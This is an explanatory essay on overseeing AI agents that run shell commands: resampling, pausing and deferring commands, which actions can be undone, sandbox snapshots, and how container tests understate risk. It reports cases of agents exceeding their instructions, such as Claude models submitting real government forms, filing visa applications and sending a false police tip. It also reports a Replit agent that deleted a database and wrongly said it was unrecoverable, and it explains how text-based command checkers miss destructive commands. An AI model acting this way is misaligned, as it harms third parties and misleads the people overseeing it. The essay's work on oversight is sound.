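# Resampling and deferring AI agents' shell commands when the effects cannot be undone

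## What do resampling, pausing and deferring a command require?

An AI agent that administers computers is a language model joined to software that carries out what the model proposes. It issues shell commands, which are lines of text that tell an operating system to do something, such as delete a file or restart a service. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of such systems, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) find the densest evidence in software engineering, with more scattered work on operations, data engineering and cloud management.

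Sometimes the model proposes a command that looks wrong, such as one that might delete too much or touch a machine unrelated to the task. Without shutting the agent down, an overseer (a person or another program) can ask the model for another command, hold the command while someone checks it, or pass the decision to someone else. On a production system, which serves real users and holds real data, how well these options work depends on what earlier commands have already done, who else is changing the system, and how long the work can wait.

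### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs. The software around the model, usually called the harness, puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a command, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

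A proposed command is only text until the harness runs it, so an overseer can step in before it takes effect. The model's only information about the machine is the output of earlier commands. If a colleague deletes a file after the model has listed it, the model may keep working from the old list.

Researchers often run this loop inside a container, an isolated environment for running programs that they can discard and recreate from a stored image. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), the model issues one command per turn and the container keeps running between turns, so a file that the model deletes in the third turn is still missing in the tenth. Discarding the container after the experiment removes the damage. Researchers can also undo damage by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state. They developed and scored resampling, pausing and deferral in resettable containers.

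### The three responses

Resampling means asking the model to generate another command from the same point instead of running the first. It works because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a different command. Programmers also use resampling to improve an agent's work. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model to score each proposed action. A high-scoring action runs at once. When the score falls below a threshold, the agent draws alternatives, the small model scores them all, and the harness runs the one with the highest score. On 500 software-repair tasks, this raised one agent's success rate from 75.5 to 77.2 per cent while comparing alternatives at only 3.4 per cent of steps. The gain is modest (the reported spread in the unaided agent's results is 1.4 points), but the method is relevant here because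 it compares the alternatives before running any of them.

Pausing means holding a proposed command while someone or something checks it. Deferring means passing the decision on the command to a person or another model. The two usually occur together, because a deferred command has to wait for an answer, but a command can be paused without being deferred, for example while a script confirms that a backup exists.

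Ordinary products include ways to pause or block an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode and an automatic mode for the company's command-line agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before every file edit and shell command. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones.

### A new proposal is not a rerun

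An overseer can "try again" in two ways. The first is to reject a command that has not run and ask for a new one. This takes another call to the model but needs no rollback, because the machine has not changed. The second applies when the agent has already run several commands, and the overseer wants to return to an earlier state and redo those steps. This requires rollback.

To produce training data, Zou and colleagues took alternative actions from the same step, ran each from the same starting state and recorded what happened. This is only possible if the starting state can be recreated. The finished system doesn't need to recreate it, because its small model predicts the effect of each candidate action and the harness executes only one.

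Trying the candidates out on a live machine, however, could let one trial interfere with the others. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) point out that if one trial run deletes a resource, it is gone for every other trial that needs it.

A rerun requires more than rewinding the conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from the prompt does not undo a file write or a request already sent to another machine. The model would then continue from a prompt that omits these actions, even though their effects remain.

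A proper rerun has to restore both the agent's context and the state of its working directory. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the two as a pair at each decision of the model. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier pair. The system restores the files and context, adds a note with lessons from the failed attempt, and lets the agent continue from there. It recovers the steps before the chosen point from a log instead of running them again.

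Restoring an earlier state resets only the directory. It does not undo network requests or calls to outside services, so an agent that sent an email after the chosen point may well send it again on the second pass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a constructed example of the same problem. An agent opens a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), then crashes before anyone records that it finished. Because the task still appears unfinished, the scheduler starts a second attempt, and the project ends up with two pull requests for one change.

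### Three conditions

Three conditions decide which of these responses is available.

**The effects so far are reversible.** *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what the agent knows, which can always be cut back by shortening its context, from what it has changed in the world, which can be undone only as far as the particular actions allow. An overseer who becomes suspicious at the fifth command is therefore left with any effects of the first four that can't be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that undoing committed effects, such as payments or deletions, was the rarest form of rollback.

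**The system does not change during the wait.** A check is valid only for the state of the system at the time of the check. Jarmak's rule for software is that a test passed by one version of a program counts for nothing with the next, however small the difference. Security engineers call the gap between verifying something and acting on it "time-of-check to time-of-use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 simulated office tasks for agents by hand and judged that 56 contained such a gap, with one step reading a calendar or an inbox and a later step assuming that it had not changed. In the one environment where they timed it separately, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds, most of it the model's thinking time. No commands were being held for review, and a ten-minute pause would make that gap roughly 350 times longer.

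These were not server tasks, but a busy server seems unlikely to change less than a calendar does. The literature is also thin. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, placed only two papers in this category, one of them Lilienthal and Hong's.

**The wait must be acceptable.** Reviews take time, and a request may have to queue behind others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for a system that can either accept a model's answer or send it to an expert. That policy defers only when the expected harm from a wrong answer outweighs the burden of the review plus the delay it causes for everything behind it in the queue. A doubtful answer that deserves review when the queue is short may therefore not deserve it when the queue is long.

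Their model adds a fixed penalty for each period that a question waits. That suits questions better than servers, where a delay can do no harm for hours and then a great deal at once. The harm also depends on where the pause falls in a sequence of commands. If the agent has stopped a service to move its files and the overseer then holds the command to restart it, users have no service until the review is over.

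The responses need these conditions in different measure:

| Response | Reversible effects | Unchanged system | Affordable wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proposal, nothing run yet | Not needed | For the seconds a new draw takes | Seconds |
| Restore and rerun | Needed for every step since the snapshot | Since the snapshot, or the restore may erase other people's work | Time to restore and repeat the steps |
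| Pausing | Not needed for the held command | Until the check ends and the command runs | Length of the check |
| Deferral | Not needed for the held command | Until the answer arrives and the command runs | Queue plus review |

The "not needed" entries apply only to the suspicious command. If the problem came from something that ran earlier, resampling or pausing can stop it from getting worse, but repairing it is a separate task that requires reversible effects.

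### A nearly full database server

Suppose an agent has to free space on a database server whose disk is 97 per cent full. The disk has 20 gigabytes left and the database writes five more every hour, so it will be full in four hours. The server runs PostgreSQL, an open-source database. According to *Disk Full Failure*, in an older edition of the PostgreSQL manual, a full data disk may stop useful work but does not corrupt data, whereas the server may shut down if the disk that holds the write-ahead log fills up. The write-ahead log is the record of changes that the database uses to recover after a crash. The agent can list files, delete old logs, delete a storage volume it believes unused, or restart the service.

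Listing files is the easy case because the command has no effects to undo. Li and colleagues base their whole method on the fact that reading a system doesn't change it. Resampling the command wastes a model call. Pausing or deferring it wastes time, and a disk filling at five gigabytes an hour loses a little under one gigabyte of free space during a ten-minute hold. An overseer who stops this command is responding to a false alarm, which is when the checker flags a harmless command as suspicious. However, the listing starts to go out of date as soon as it appears, and each later command relies on it.

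Deleting old logs can destroy data, though it sounds nearly as safe. Up to version 9.6, PostgreSQL kept its write-ahead log in a directory named `pg_xlog`. Users mistook the contents for disposable log files and deleted them, permanently losing data, so PostgreSQL renamed the directory in version 10. *PostgreSQL*, a guide for engineers at the software hosting company GitLab, treats removing old write-ahead files by hand as a last resort, since deleting one wrong file can lose the server. It also describes a file named `DO_NOT_MOVE_THIS_FILE`, which is kept on the disk so that engineers can delete it when they need space. A checker that judges deletions by file and directory names would probably flag the removal of this file, which is safe, and allow the far more dangerous removal of write-ahead files.

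Resampling has to happen before the command runs, because it cannot restore deleted files. If the agent proposes to clear `pg_xlog`, resampling may produce a command that removes month-old text logs instead. A pause gives a reviewer time to compare the file names with the database's record of which files it still needs for recovery. The result of that check can become outdated if a standby server (a second copy that follows the first) loses its connection during the pause, because the standby may then need files that were spare when the reviewer looked. GitLab describes a standby that fell behind in this way. Without archived copies of the missing files, engineers have to clone the standby again, which takes several hours. Deferring to a database administrator makes sense if the administrator answers within the four hours.

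The volume is the worst of the four for an agent to get wrong. A volume is storage that containers use but that exists outside them, and Docker, whose software runs containers, notes that it keeps its data after the containers that used it are gone. A volume that no container is using may therefore hold leftover data that nobody needs, or the only copy of a customer database whose container somebody removed this morning to upgrade it. Docker requires a volume to be detached before removal, according to Docker's *Persisting container data*, but this protects only storage in active use, and the customer database's volume is already detached.

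Resampling might produce a plan to copy the volume to another machine before deleting it, which would make the deletion reversible. Pausing helps only if the checker can find out what the volume is for, and another listing of the disk won't show that, so the natural response is to defer to whoever created the volume. If that person takes until tomorrow, the disk will fill first, so the agent needs another way to free space in the meantime. A colleague may also attach the volume, write new exports to it and detach it before the approval arrives. The deletion would then destroy those exports, and recreating a container would restore only the programs in its image.

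Restarting a PostgreSQL server when the disk is full can be a mistake on some file systems, though a checker might well approve the command because it deletes nothing. The PostgreSQL wiki's *ENOSPC* page (named after the error code for a full disk) explains that on systems such as ZFS and Btrfs, the database may be unable to write out data it has already accepted. It then cannot shut down cleanly, because it has to write that data first. If it crashes, it cannot start again until someone frees space. Without a restart, the server might keep answering read-only queries.

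Resampling takes little compute here too, and a new sample may well free disk space before restarting the server. Pausing or deferring the restart changes the conditions it will run under, because the disk keeps filling while the server runs. A reviewer may correctly judge the restart safe when the disk is 97 per cent full, but if the approval comes through four hours later, the command will run on a full disk.

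## Which shell commands cannot be undone?

Of the commands open to the agent on the nearly full database server, only listing the files left nothing to undo. *Revisable by Design* has names for the differences among the rest. It sorts an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent:

- Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, for example reading a file or querying a database.
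- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that sets a flag can unset it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a later action (the compensation) can offset the effect well enough. An agent that booked a ticket can cancel it and pay the fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

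The first class is called "idempotent", which here means that the action changes nothing. The name is awkward because programmers normally use it for any operation that has the same effect when run twice as when run once, and deleting a file fits that description.

The agent's context does not need to be classified by reversibility, since the harness can always truncate it. The paper does not count the time already spent, which is reasonable when choosing how far to roll back but less reasonable on a server whose disk is filling up.

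Knowing the classes can save a lot of work. In the paper's experiment, a user changed the request halfway through a task. One method kept everything up to the first action that conflicted with the new request, compensated for that action and carried on. It discarded an average of 0.78 actions per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart, and the results were about equally good (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). But the tools were simulated and came labelled with their classes, whereas shell commands have no such labels, so someone has to work out the class of each one.

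### Getting back to the starting state

Automated planning, the branch of computer science that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, has a stricter definition. An action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state before it. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, treat a state as the set of facts that are currently true. An action *a* is then "uniformly reversible" over a set of states *S* if there is one sequence π such that, from every state *s* in *S* where *a* can run, running *a* and then π leads back to *s*:

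π[a[s]] = s

The command `mkdir reports` passes, if we ignore timestamps. It works only where no `reports` exists, and `rmdir reports` leads back.

Whether a command can be undone depends heavily on *S*, the set of possible starting states. The command `chmod 600 notes.txt` makes a file private to its owner, whatever its permissions were before. If everyone could read the file in every state in *S*, one command restores that access. If *S* also contains states where only a certain group could read it, no single sequence of commands works for all of them, because the file ends up with the same permissions in each case. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the general rule, taken from earlier work: if an action changes something that its preconditions do not fix, different starting states can become the same state, and no single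 undo procedure can restore them all.

Deleting a file with `rm` is an extreme case because the resulting state is the same whatever the file contained, so the contents cannot be recovered from it. Saving a copy beforehand solves this by keeping the contents elsewhere in the state. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC similarly recommends leaving critical changes to scripts, which can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation.

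The planning definition has two gaps on a shared system, and the first is that it leaves out other people. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

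The second gap is that restoring the starting state can itself do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's paragraph in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved copy with the current one removed only the agent's edit, but it left the decision to a person when both edits touched the same line. In another test, the agent created a database table, somebody added a row, and the undo procedure dropped the table, deleting the row. This still satisfied the planning definition because the database was back in the state it had been in before the agent acted.

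### From reading a log to leaking a password

Reading a log belongs to the first class. Editing a file usually belongs to the second if Git, a version control system, tracks the file. According to CSIRO Data School's *Undoing things*, Git users can recover any version they have committed, meaning saved as a snapshot, but they can't recover uncommitted changes once those are deleted. An agent that overwrites a tracked file may therefore destroy a colleague's uncommitted work.

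GNU, the project behind the version of `rm` on most Linux systems, warns that the contents of a file deleted with `rm` can usually be recovered. According to the manual's page on *shred*, a tool for destroying files properly, ordinary deletion removes the index entry that records where the data is, but the data itself remains until something else overwrites it. On a busy system with a nearly full drive, that can happen within seconds. The database server in the example is such a system, so nobody should count on recovering a deleted file there.

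Dropping a database table deletes the table and its rows. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, let the user undo this while the transaction (a group of changes that take effect together) is still open. Committing the transaction makes the change durable, and the rows are then gone unless a copy exists. An agent may never have a chance to undo a change before it is committed. In a tool for the SQLite database that Waghmare and Sufi tested, each update committed before the tool returned its result, so a later rollback had no open transaction to act on.

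Destroying an encryption key can be worse than deleting data, because it makes every copy encrypted under that key unreadable, including backups. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, therefore imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the customer can cancel the deletion. After that, the loss is permanent, with a few exceptions for particular kinds of key. Customers may not discover during the wait that they still need the key, because AWS keeps no record of how much data depends on it, and systems that already hold a decrypted working key may run normally until they next need the main one. A server that restarts once a quarter could run for the whole waiting period without a fault. If the key is a public-private pair, outsiders can keep encrypting messages with the public key, with no warning that nobody will be able to read them.

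An agent can at best offset the effects of publishing a package (a bundle of code for others to install). npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, lets the publisher withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Withdrawal is irreversible and nobody can reuse the version number, so an agent that withdraws the wrong version can't restore it under the same number.

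*Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), which has only two classes, counts it as irreversible because the software running the agent can't restore the earlier state on its own. Each classification is defensible for some emails, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but doesn't help a customer whose medical records went to a stranger.

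Exposing a secret can't be fully undone either. If an agent puts a password into a shared code repository, the first step is to revoke or replace the password, and GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* notes that this may be enough. This compensates for the leak but doesn't reverse anything somebody did with the password in the meantime. Leaked personal data can't be revoked at all. Removing the text is harder than revoking a password. The owner can't delete it from other people's copies of the repository, a colleague who uploads from an old copy brings it back, and the clean-up may discard work that others have added since.

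### One delete command, three outcomes

For several of these classes, whether a command can be undone depends on circumstances. For a deletion, it depends mainly on where the copies are. How useful a copy is depends on its recovery point and recovery time. The recovery point is how much recent data a restore loses, expressed as the time between the last usable copy and the accident. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the service running again.

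The database server in the earlier example holds about 650 gigabytes and gains five more every hour. Suppose the agent deletes the volume that holds all of this data at 5 p.m., and the last backup, on another machine, is from 2 a.m. The recovery point is 15 hours, so 75 gigabytes of new data are lost. Copying the other 575 gigabytes back at 230 gigabytes an hour takes two and a half hours, and starting and checking the database takes, say, another hour and a half, so the recovery time is four hours. Hourly backups would reduce the loss to five gigabytes at most, but the restore would still take about four hours.

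Now suppose the hosting company keeps deleted volumes for a week before erasing them, or that the backups were on the volume itself:

| Where the copies are | Recovery point | Recovery time | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host keeps deleted volumes for a week | No data lost | Perhaps ten minutes | Reversible |
| Nightly backup on another machine | 15 hours | 4 hours | Compensable, if the owner can live with the loss |
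| Backups on the deleted volume | Everything lost | No restore possible | Irreversible |

The command is identical in all three rows. PocketOS, a software company, had the third arrangement when an agent deleted its database. Even in the first row, the command's effects aren't strictly reversible, because users had no service for ten minutes.

A command's class also depends on when someone tries to undo it and who tries. On the eighth day, the case in the first row falls under one of the other rows. If only the host's support staff can restore the volume, the agent fails Waghmare and Sufi's second requirement, and recovery takes as long as support takes to answer.

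An agent can be wrong about whether a command can be undone. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, and told him that it was impossible to restore. According to IT Brew, the company's saved checkpoints did reverse the deletion, and Replit then changed the agent so that it looks up the documentation first. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly believes a backup exists may go ahead with a command that cannot be undone.

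### Why the text of a command is a poor guide

A checker usually receives the command before any information about these circumstances, and many checkers judge by the text. One harness described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) refuses commands such as `rm -rf` and `git push` and runs others, such as `cat` and `git branch`, without asking. Such lists catch the obvious cases, but a checker that compares only the opening words would also allow `git branch -D`, which deletes a branch, and `cat /dev/null > orders.db`, which empties a file. The harness also doesn't track which files a shell command has touched, so it wouldn't detect such changes afterwards. Command names mislead people too. *CogTax* (2026), a scheme for teaching the command line, lists `rm` under "Basic Modifications and Reversible Operations", though it notes that students should be careful.

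Variables make this harder, because the shell replaces them with their values only when the command runs. If `$name` is empty, `rm -r users/$name` becomes `rm -r users/` and deletes every user's directory. One study task in *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) uses a script that deletes the user directories named in a text file, where a blank line produces this error. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) cites a real case, in which a script for Steam, the games platform, wiped users' hard drives because of a misunderstanding about how the shell expands such expressions. Three of the seven programmers in Horowitz and Heer's study put `echo` in front of a dangerous command to print the expanded version instead of running it. A checker could do the same, but the values may change before the command runs.

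The command `./cleanup.sh` contains almost no information about what the script does, so to classify it, a checker has to read the file and follow every program it calls. Some tools predict the effects of shell scripts, but one of them, Shseer, needs a complete specification of each command, including what it does for a given starting file system (*Caruca*, 2025). Databases have the same problem on a smaller scale. A query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads, but it can call a function that deletes rows.

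Some commands also act on whatever is current when they run. Waghmare and Sufi tested a Git command that undoes the latest snapshot. When a colleague had saved a snapshot after the agent's, the command undid the colleague's and left the agent's in place. Pausing such a command could therefore change what it undoes.

It is even harder to tell from a command's text what its credentials allow. An agent may send a request to a cloud provider with an access token stored as `DNS_TOKEN`. The name suggests that the token can only change DNS records, but if it has full rights over the account, a mistaken request can delete storage. Only the provider's permission records would show what the token can do.

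Finally, commands that are reversible individually can be irreversible together. If a server has a file and one backup of it, deleting either is reversible because it can be restored from the other, but deleting both is not. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a chain of actions by its least reversible step, which would miss this case if both deletions were scored against the state before the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes the same criticism of ordinary permission systems, which evaluate each request separately. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and allowed to send data out, even though the two together amount to a leak.

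Waghmare and Sufi tried a rule for this last case. Once an agent has read any data, the rule treats every action that could send data out as irreversible unless someone has approved the destination. They applied it to recorded runs, 29 of which contained a successful attack that they could trace to a particular action. The rule would have stopped that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that stops only writes would have stopped it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it needed nine more approvals on top of 1,895. The whole advantage came from counting web page fetches as a possible way to send data out, so the result depends heavily on that choice.

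Careful human labelling doesn't settle which commands can be undone either. The same authors drafted classes for 536 tools that agents use, and one of them then reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI model. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Part of the disagreement was about whether to count outside observers and who would carry out the recovery. These tools had names and documentation, so they ought to be easier to classify than arbitrary shell text.

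### Is everything reversible at some price?

Arguably, the fourth class is nearly empty, since staff can retype lost orders from emailed receipts and a specialist firm can sometimes rebuild a damaged disk. *Revisable by Design* partly allows for this by including actions whose compensation costs too much, so the line between "compensable" and "irreversible" depends on the budget.

Canonaco and colleagues accept this and include the budget in their definition by asking whether an action is reversible within a cost *k*. They distinguish the lowest possible cost of undoing the action from a guaranteed maximum. In their online shopping example, each of the agent's steps costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart never costs more than 1 to undo. Getting from a placed order back to a full cart costs at least 3 if the order hasn't shipped (cancel, search again,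 add again) and at least 12 if it has. There is no upper limit, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it again, even if the agent is bound to succeed eventually. Restoring from backup is similar, since the four hours above assume that the restore works the first time.

This difference was common in their tests on standard planning problems. Of 1,871 actions, they found 383 that could be undone with a guaranteed limit on the effort required. Another 506 were certain to be undone eventually, but with no limit on the effort. They proved 158 irreversible even with unlimited effort, and their tests left most of the rest undecided. The proportions will differ on real servers.

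So the objection is right about many deletions, where recovery depends on how much work the owner will pay for. It fails where the information no longer exists anywhere, because no amount of paid work can determine which of the possible files was the deleted one. It also fails for disclosure, because a stranger who has read a medical record can't be paid to forget it.

For an overseer, an action is irreversible if no available step can restore the earlier state with acceptable loss. Whoever bears the loss decides what is acceptable, and the overseer needs to know this before the command runs. An online shop may survive losing 15 hours of orders because it can ask its customers what they ordered, but a hospital that loses 15 hours of patient-monitor readings can't take them again.

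## Why are retries cheap in a test container, and what does the container leave out?

Researchers who test agents rarely have to weigh losses like these, because they can restore the whole machine to its earlier state. The machine is usually a sandbox, meaning a container or virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) that only the agent uses. How quickly they can restore it depends on how much they must copy.

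### Saving and restoring a sandbox

A sandbox's state consists of the files on its disk and the memory of its running programs. Containers usually keep their files in layers. The lower layers are read-only and hold the original image, while a writable layer on top holds every change. When a program edits a file from a lower layer, the file system copies it to the top layer and changes the copy, and when the program deletes one, the file system only adds a marker that hides it.

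To save the files, the system makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer above it. To restore them, it returns to the earlier set of layers and adds a new empty one. If an agent deletes a saved database in a sandbox, the data remains in the layer below, and restoring it takes no longer than restoring a text file. On the database server in the earlier example, copying the backup took two and a half hours.

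The standard Linux version of this file system can't change its layers while programs have files open. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version that can, and it switches layers in about 0.2 milliseconds.

Saving memory takes more work. A Linux tool called CRIU can write a running program's memory, threads and list of open files to disk and rebuild the program from them. DeltaBox does this in the background, but it also has a faster method. Between two actions, it "forks" the agent's process, creating a copy that shares the original's memory until one of them changes something, and then freezes the copy. To go back, it stops the current process and forks a new one from the frozen copy.

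The files and the memory have to come from the same moment. If the system restores only the files, a running program may still hold data in memory that is no longer on the disk. If it restores only the memory, the program resumes with files that have changed since the memory was saved. DeltaBox therefore saves both between the agent's actions.

The third method is to save the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This means pausing the machine, recording its memory and disk, and letting it continue. E2B and CubeSandbox, two systems for running agents' sandboxes, both do this. Dong and colleagues timed the methods on recorded software-repair runs, in which the agent often went back to an earlier point and tried something else:

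| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat the earlier commands | Files | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox | Whole virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | Whole virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Files and process memory | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Copying files accounts for only 4 per cent of the 14.2 seconds. The rest is spent restarting the agent and rerunning its earlier commands. DeltaBox is faster mainly because it records only what has changed, and a typical step changes about 12 per cent of the process memory and 0.005 per cent of the files. It also saves while the agent is waiting for the model's next reply, so the agent loses no time. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen duplicate to free memory, it restores from the copy on disk in about 9 milliseconds.

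These differences matter to researchers whose agents restore a saved state dozens of times per task. Saving and restoring took 41.5 per cent of the running time on E2B and 46.3 per cent on CubeSandbox, compared with 1 to 2 per cent on DeltaBox. For an overseer who wants one retry, all of them are fast. Even E2B, at 0.42 seconds, is about 34,000 times faster than the four-hour recovery on the database server.

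A checker's mistakes also matter less when the container is easy to restore. DeltaBox has an optional setting that skips the memory snapshot after commands such as `cat` and `grep`, which it matches against a list of read-only commands. Judging commands by their text is unreliable, but a wrong guess here does little harm because DeltaBox still saves the file layer whenever something has written to it.

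### What the snapshot leaves out

DeltaBox restores only part of the state inside the sandbox and nothing outside it. It does not restore the operating system's kernel, the program that handles network connections or any files outside the task's directory. For requests that reach outside the sandbox, Dong and colleagues distinguish between those the agent can repeat, such as downloading a package, and those that change something on another machine, such as writing to a remote database. Changes on another machine can't be undone without support from that machine.

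Suppose the database server belongs to an online shop, and at 2:20 p.m. an overseer restores it to its state at 2:00. Some things stay as they were at 2:20:

- **Remote services.** The payment provider still has the charges from those 20 minutes, but the shop's database no longer has the orders they paid for.
- **Users.** Customers have read their confirmation emails and expect a delivery. A colleague who read a report at 2:10 may already have acted on it.
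- **The clock.** A job that ran at 2:10 has left no trace on the server, so a scheduler that looks for missed jobs may run it again.
- **Credentials.** A login token that was valid until 2:15 is back in a program's memory, but it no longer works. The program may have replaced it at 2:12, and the restore has erased the replacement.

The restore also erases other people's work, as it did with the colleague's paragraph in Waghmare and Sufi's test. Here it erases every order placed after 2:00, including those unrelated to the agent.

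None of this comes up in an ordinary test container, which has no customers, colleagues or payment provider. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "model gap" for the difference between the environment a test assumes and the one where the software will run. The gap can involve timing, workloads, failures or outside services. In one of their examples, a test replaces an outside service with a stand-in that doesn't enforce rate limits, the caps on how many requests a client may send. An agent that retries constantly would do well in that test, but the real service would block it. They argue that testers can narrow the gap but generally can't prove they have closed it, because the world keeps changing.

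### How resetting changes a score

Suppose one command in 1,000 does lasting damage, and each command carries this risk independently of the others. If researchers reset the container before every command, 1,000 commands will damage one container on average, and they will report a damage rate of 0.1 per cent. On a system that keeps its state, the chance of at least one damaging command in 1,000 is

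1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Both figures are correct, and the expected number of damaging commands is one in each case. But in the first case the damage affects one disposable container in a thousand, and in the second it affects the only server the owner has.

Resetting the container also protects later commands, because each of the 1,000 starts from a clean state. On the system without resets, if nobody repairs the damage, an average of about 368 of the 1,000 commands run after something has already gone wrong. A test with resets doesn't measure how the agent behaves in that situation, for example whether it notices the damage or makes it worse.

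The 63 per cent is correct only if the commands are independent, and real mistakes often aren't. An agent that has misunderstood a path may use the wrong one several times in a row. If damaging commands always came in groups of ten, with the same average rate, the chance of any damage in 1,000 commands would fall to about 10 per cent, but the damage would be worse when it happened. You can't tell these cases apart from an average rate measured in fresh containers.

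A checker that stops nine in ten damaging commands lowers their rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The risk of any damage over 1,000 commands falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. This is a large improvement, but if the agent runs 1,000 commands a week, the cumulative risk will be back at 63 per cent after ten weeks.

Resets also make retries look better than they would be on a live system. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 computer infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a database or repairing a storage cluster. Each combination attempted every task three times, each time in a freshly built environment. With the model Kimi K2.7 Code, 55.6 per cent of attempts were perfect, but 75 per cent of tasks had at least one perfect attempt. For Fable 5, the strongest model, the figures were 77.8 and 83.3 per cent.

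The higher figure in each pair applies only if someone can run three attempts and keep the best. On a live server, the second attempt starts with whatever the first one left behind. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using the best-of-three figure to estimate how reliable an agent would be working alone.

Tests in a container understate the harm of false alarms, because the agent only has to make one more model call to get another command. On a live system, a false alarm can cause an outage, for example if it delays restarting a stopped service.

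This affects how suspicious a checker should be. Let *p* be the probability that a command is damaging, *D* the cost of the damage and *C* the cost of a false alarm. If holding a damaging command always prevents the damage, holding is worthwhile when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If damage costs as much as 10,000 model calls and *C* is one call, as in the container, the checker should hold any command with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of causing damage. If a false alarm in production costs as much as 500 calls on average, the threshold rises to nearly 5 per cent, and a checker tuned in the container would hold far too many commands on the live system. Damage may also cost more in production, which would lower the threshold. A container test can therefore set the threshold correctly only if its ratio between the two costs matches the ratio in production.

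### When the test environment leaks

All of this assumes that the container keeps the agent's effects inside, which isn't always true. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models affected real systems, mostly during tests. In one of its four categories of cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.

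In one evaluation, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Search Engine Journal, the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times during the evaluation.

In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. It misidentified the commit, the step at which an effect becomes durable or visible outside. An overseer who plans to pause the agent just before the commit can make the same mistake, particularly if the practice site has a confirmation page that the real one lacks.

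While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but didn't cover forms. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* dates the tip to 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

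Resetting the test environment would not have helped in any of these cases, because the forms were already on someone else's computer. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for the cases it has disclosed, but the impact was small partly because the police website's spam filter caught the tip before it reached an investigator.

The US State Department also counted 20 visa applications from an Anthropic model and processed none of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both dates in 2026. Anthropic did not name the agency in the practice-form case, so it is unclear whether the visa applications are the same incident.

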